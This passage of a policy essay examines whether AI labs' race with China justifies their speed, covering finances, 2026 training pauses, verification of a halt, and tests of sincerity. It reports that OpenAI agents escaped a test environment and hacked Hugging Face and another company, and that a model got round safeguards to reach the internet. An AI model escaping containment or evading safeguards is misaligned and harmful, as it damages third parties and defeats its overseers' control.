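Both companies talked about the benefits of AI long before anybody asked what they would do without a Chinese rival, so they did not adopt these reasons to replace the rivalry. But the reasons justify building AI better than they justify building it at full speed. As Amodei says, a cure is worth having sooner, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also thinks an extra year or two spent on safety before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce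 the danger.

The financial reasons to keep developing AI do not depend on China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. Axios reported that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Much of the construction for AI also relies on borrowed money. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. They will owe interest on those bonds even if Chinese laboratories close.

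Few weapons programs have had a constituency that large, and AI companies also depend less on government orders. The government was the only American buyer for the F-22, so Lockheed Martin needed a threat to justify the next order. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, who would still be customers if China stopped developing AI. A Chinese halt would therefore affect politics more than sales. It would remove the standard objection to laws that slow American companies, and a slowdown would then depend on whether Congress passed such laws.

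A company's stated wish to slow down may do little by itself, as events at Anthropic in the autumn suggest. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei published his September essay while METR was making that assessment. But he had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and much of the speed came from research already under way.

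### When companies have stopped

AI companies sometimes delay development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause was one of several delays in 2026.

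| When | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Part of its training of frontier models | Agents had hacked Hugging Face and another company |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
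| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next-generation model | It wanted more time for security and alignment |

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's September training delay, and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) covers the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could go on longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who had already moved.

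The delays show that companies can accept some commercial loss. Six weeks is longer than the one-month lead in the example above. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. But that is only one morning's trading, and the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because there had been rumours all weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

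But the companies attributed all of these decisions to problems with their own models or safeguards, and none cited a wider lead over China. The delays were also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it, and that the delay was meant to push them towards a larger delay. These cases support the claim that companies stop when something frightens them, but they are little evidence of whether companies would stop because a rival had.

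### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, the same day Bessent said America could not pause. He described a race between two San Francisco companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He also said he believed the company was trying its best, and did not announce that he was leaving. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was more suspicious of the industry's warnings. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists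 to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits.

Joseph Rotblat was ordered to keep silent when he left Los Alamos, and his reasons stayed unpublished for 40 years. Coxon could explain his departure the same day, and in November he spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters. Better information about why people leave has not obviously led to more departures. Hubinger's reason for confidence in Anthropic resembles Amodei's case for the company's existence, which is that everybody is safer with careful people at the frontier than without them. That argument is weaker because a careful person at any other laboratory could use it equally well.

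### What a verified Chinese halt would need

In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which took the proposal more seriously, it could work only if both the United States and China took part.

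A halt in AI development would be harder to verify than a ban on missiles. Under the 1987 American-Soviet treaty, inspectors could watch factories and see missiles destroyed. A training run may take place in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, and a company can copy a finished model in minutes. To verify a Chinese halt, inspectors would have to know where the large data centres were, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and what the chips were doing. Satellites can help locate the data centres, though Epoch AI could only roughly estimate how many chips one Chinese site held.

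Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the electrical capacity of new data centres, because self-improving AI will need enormous amounts of electricity. Each government could check the other's compliance fairly well from outside. But a cap would leave existing data centres running, and researchers could still find ways to do more with them.

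A larger lead gives inspectors more time to detect cheating. If China halted while eight months behind, American companies halted in response, and China then restarted in secret, it would catch up in eight months at its old pace. It would catch up in four if AI had doubled China's rate of progress, as METR estimates AI has roughly done at Anthropic. American companies would need to discover the restart early enough to resume before China caught up. They could resume faster than the Air Force could have restarted F-22 production, because they would still have their chips and models.

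China would also need a reason to agree. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while the United States keeps its export controls, and says the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead. Chinese leaders may wonder why they should accept inspections that would keep China in second place. American companies would have to accept similar inspections, and Anthropic is already reluctant to publish evidence that might help its competitors.

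The governments have made only a small start. In September the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI with China. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI research before anyone needs them. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Neither statement mentions a limit on the pace of development.

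### How to tell whether the argument is sincere

People who defend speed by pointing to China should be able to say how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but has not promised to slow down at that point. Setting a figure in advance, with a named measure and an outside judge, would be good evidence of sincerity, while raising it each time the leading country got close would be evidence against it.

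Another sign is how they respond to news. Someone who called for haste because the gap with China was closing should want less haste if the gap widens, as some commentators expected it to in November. If he instead says the wider gap proves the policy is working and must continue, no information about China could change his mind.

The administration could easily test Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause by offering a mutual pause with inspections. If Beijing refused, Bessent would have been right, and the United States would have lost little by asking. Until someone makes the offer, his claim is only an assumption. An official who sincerely made this claim would also want American intelligence to look for signs of Chinese restraint as carefully as for signs of progress.

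Companies' positions on domestic law are also evidence of how much the rivalry with China drives them. A single 60-day wait for all American companies could not by itself give China the lead when the gap is seven or eight months, and outside audits would delay them even less. A company that opposes such rules because of China would have to explain how so short a delay could matter. It may have other good objections, for instance to 50 states writing different rules, but those are not about China.

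Anthropic will provide some evidence about itself in January, when it has to decide whether to resume training its next model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month. The framework could define a "significant lead" in months and let someone outside the company decide whether Anthropic has one.
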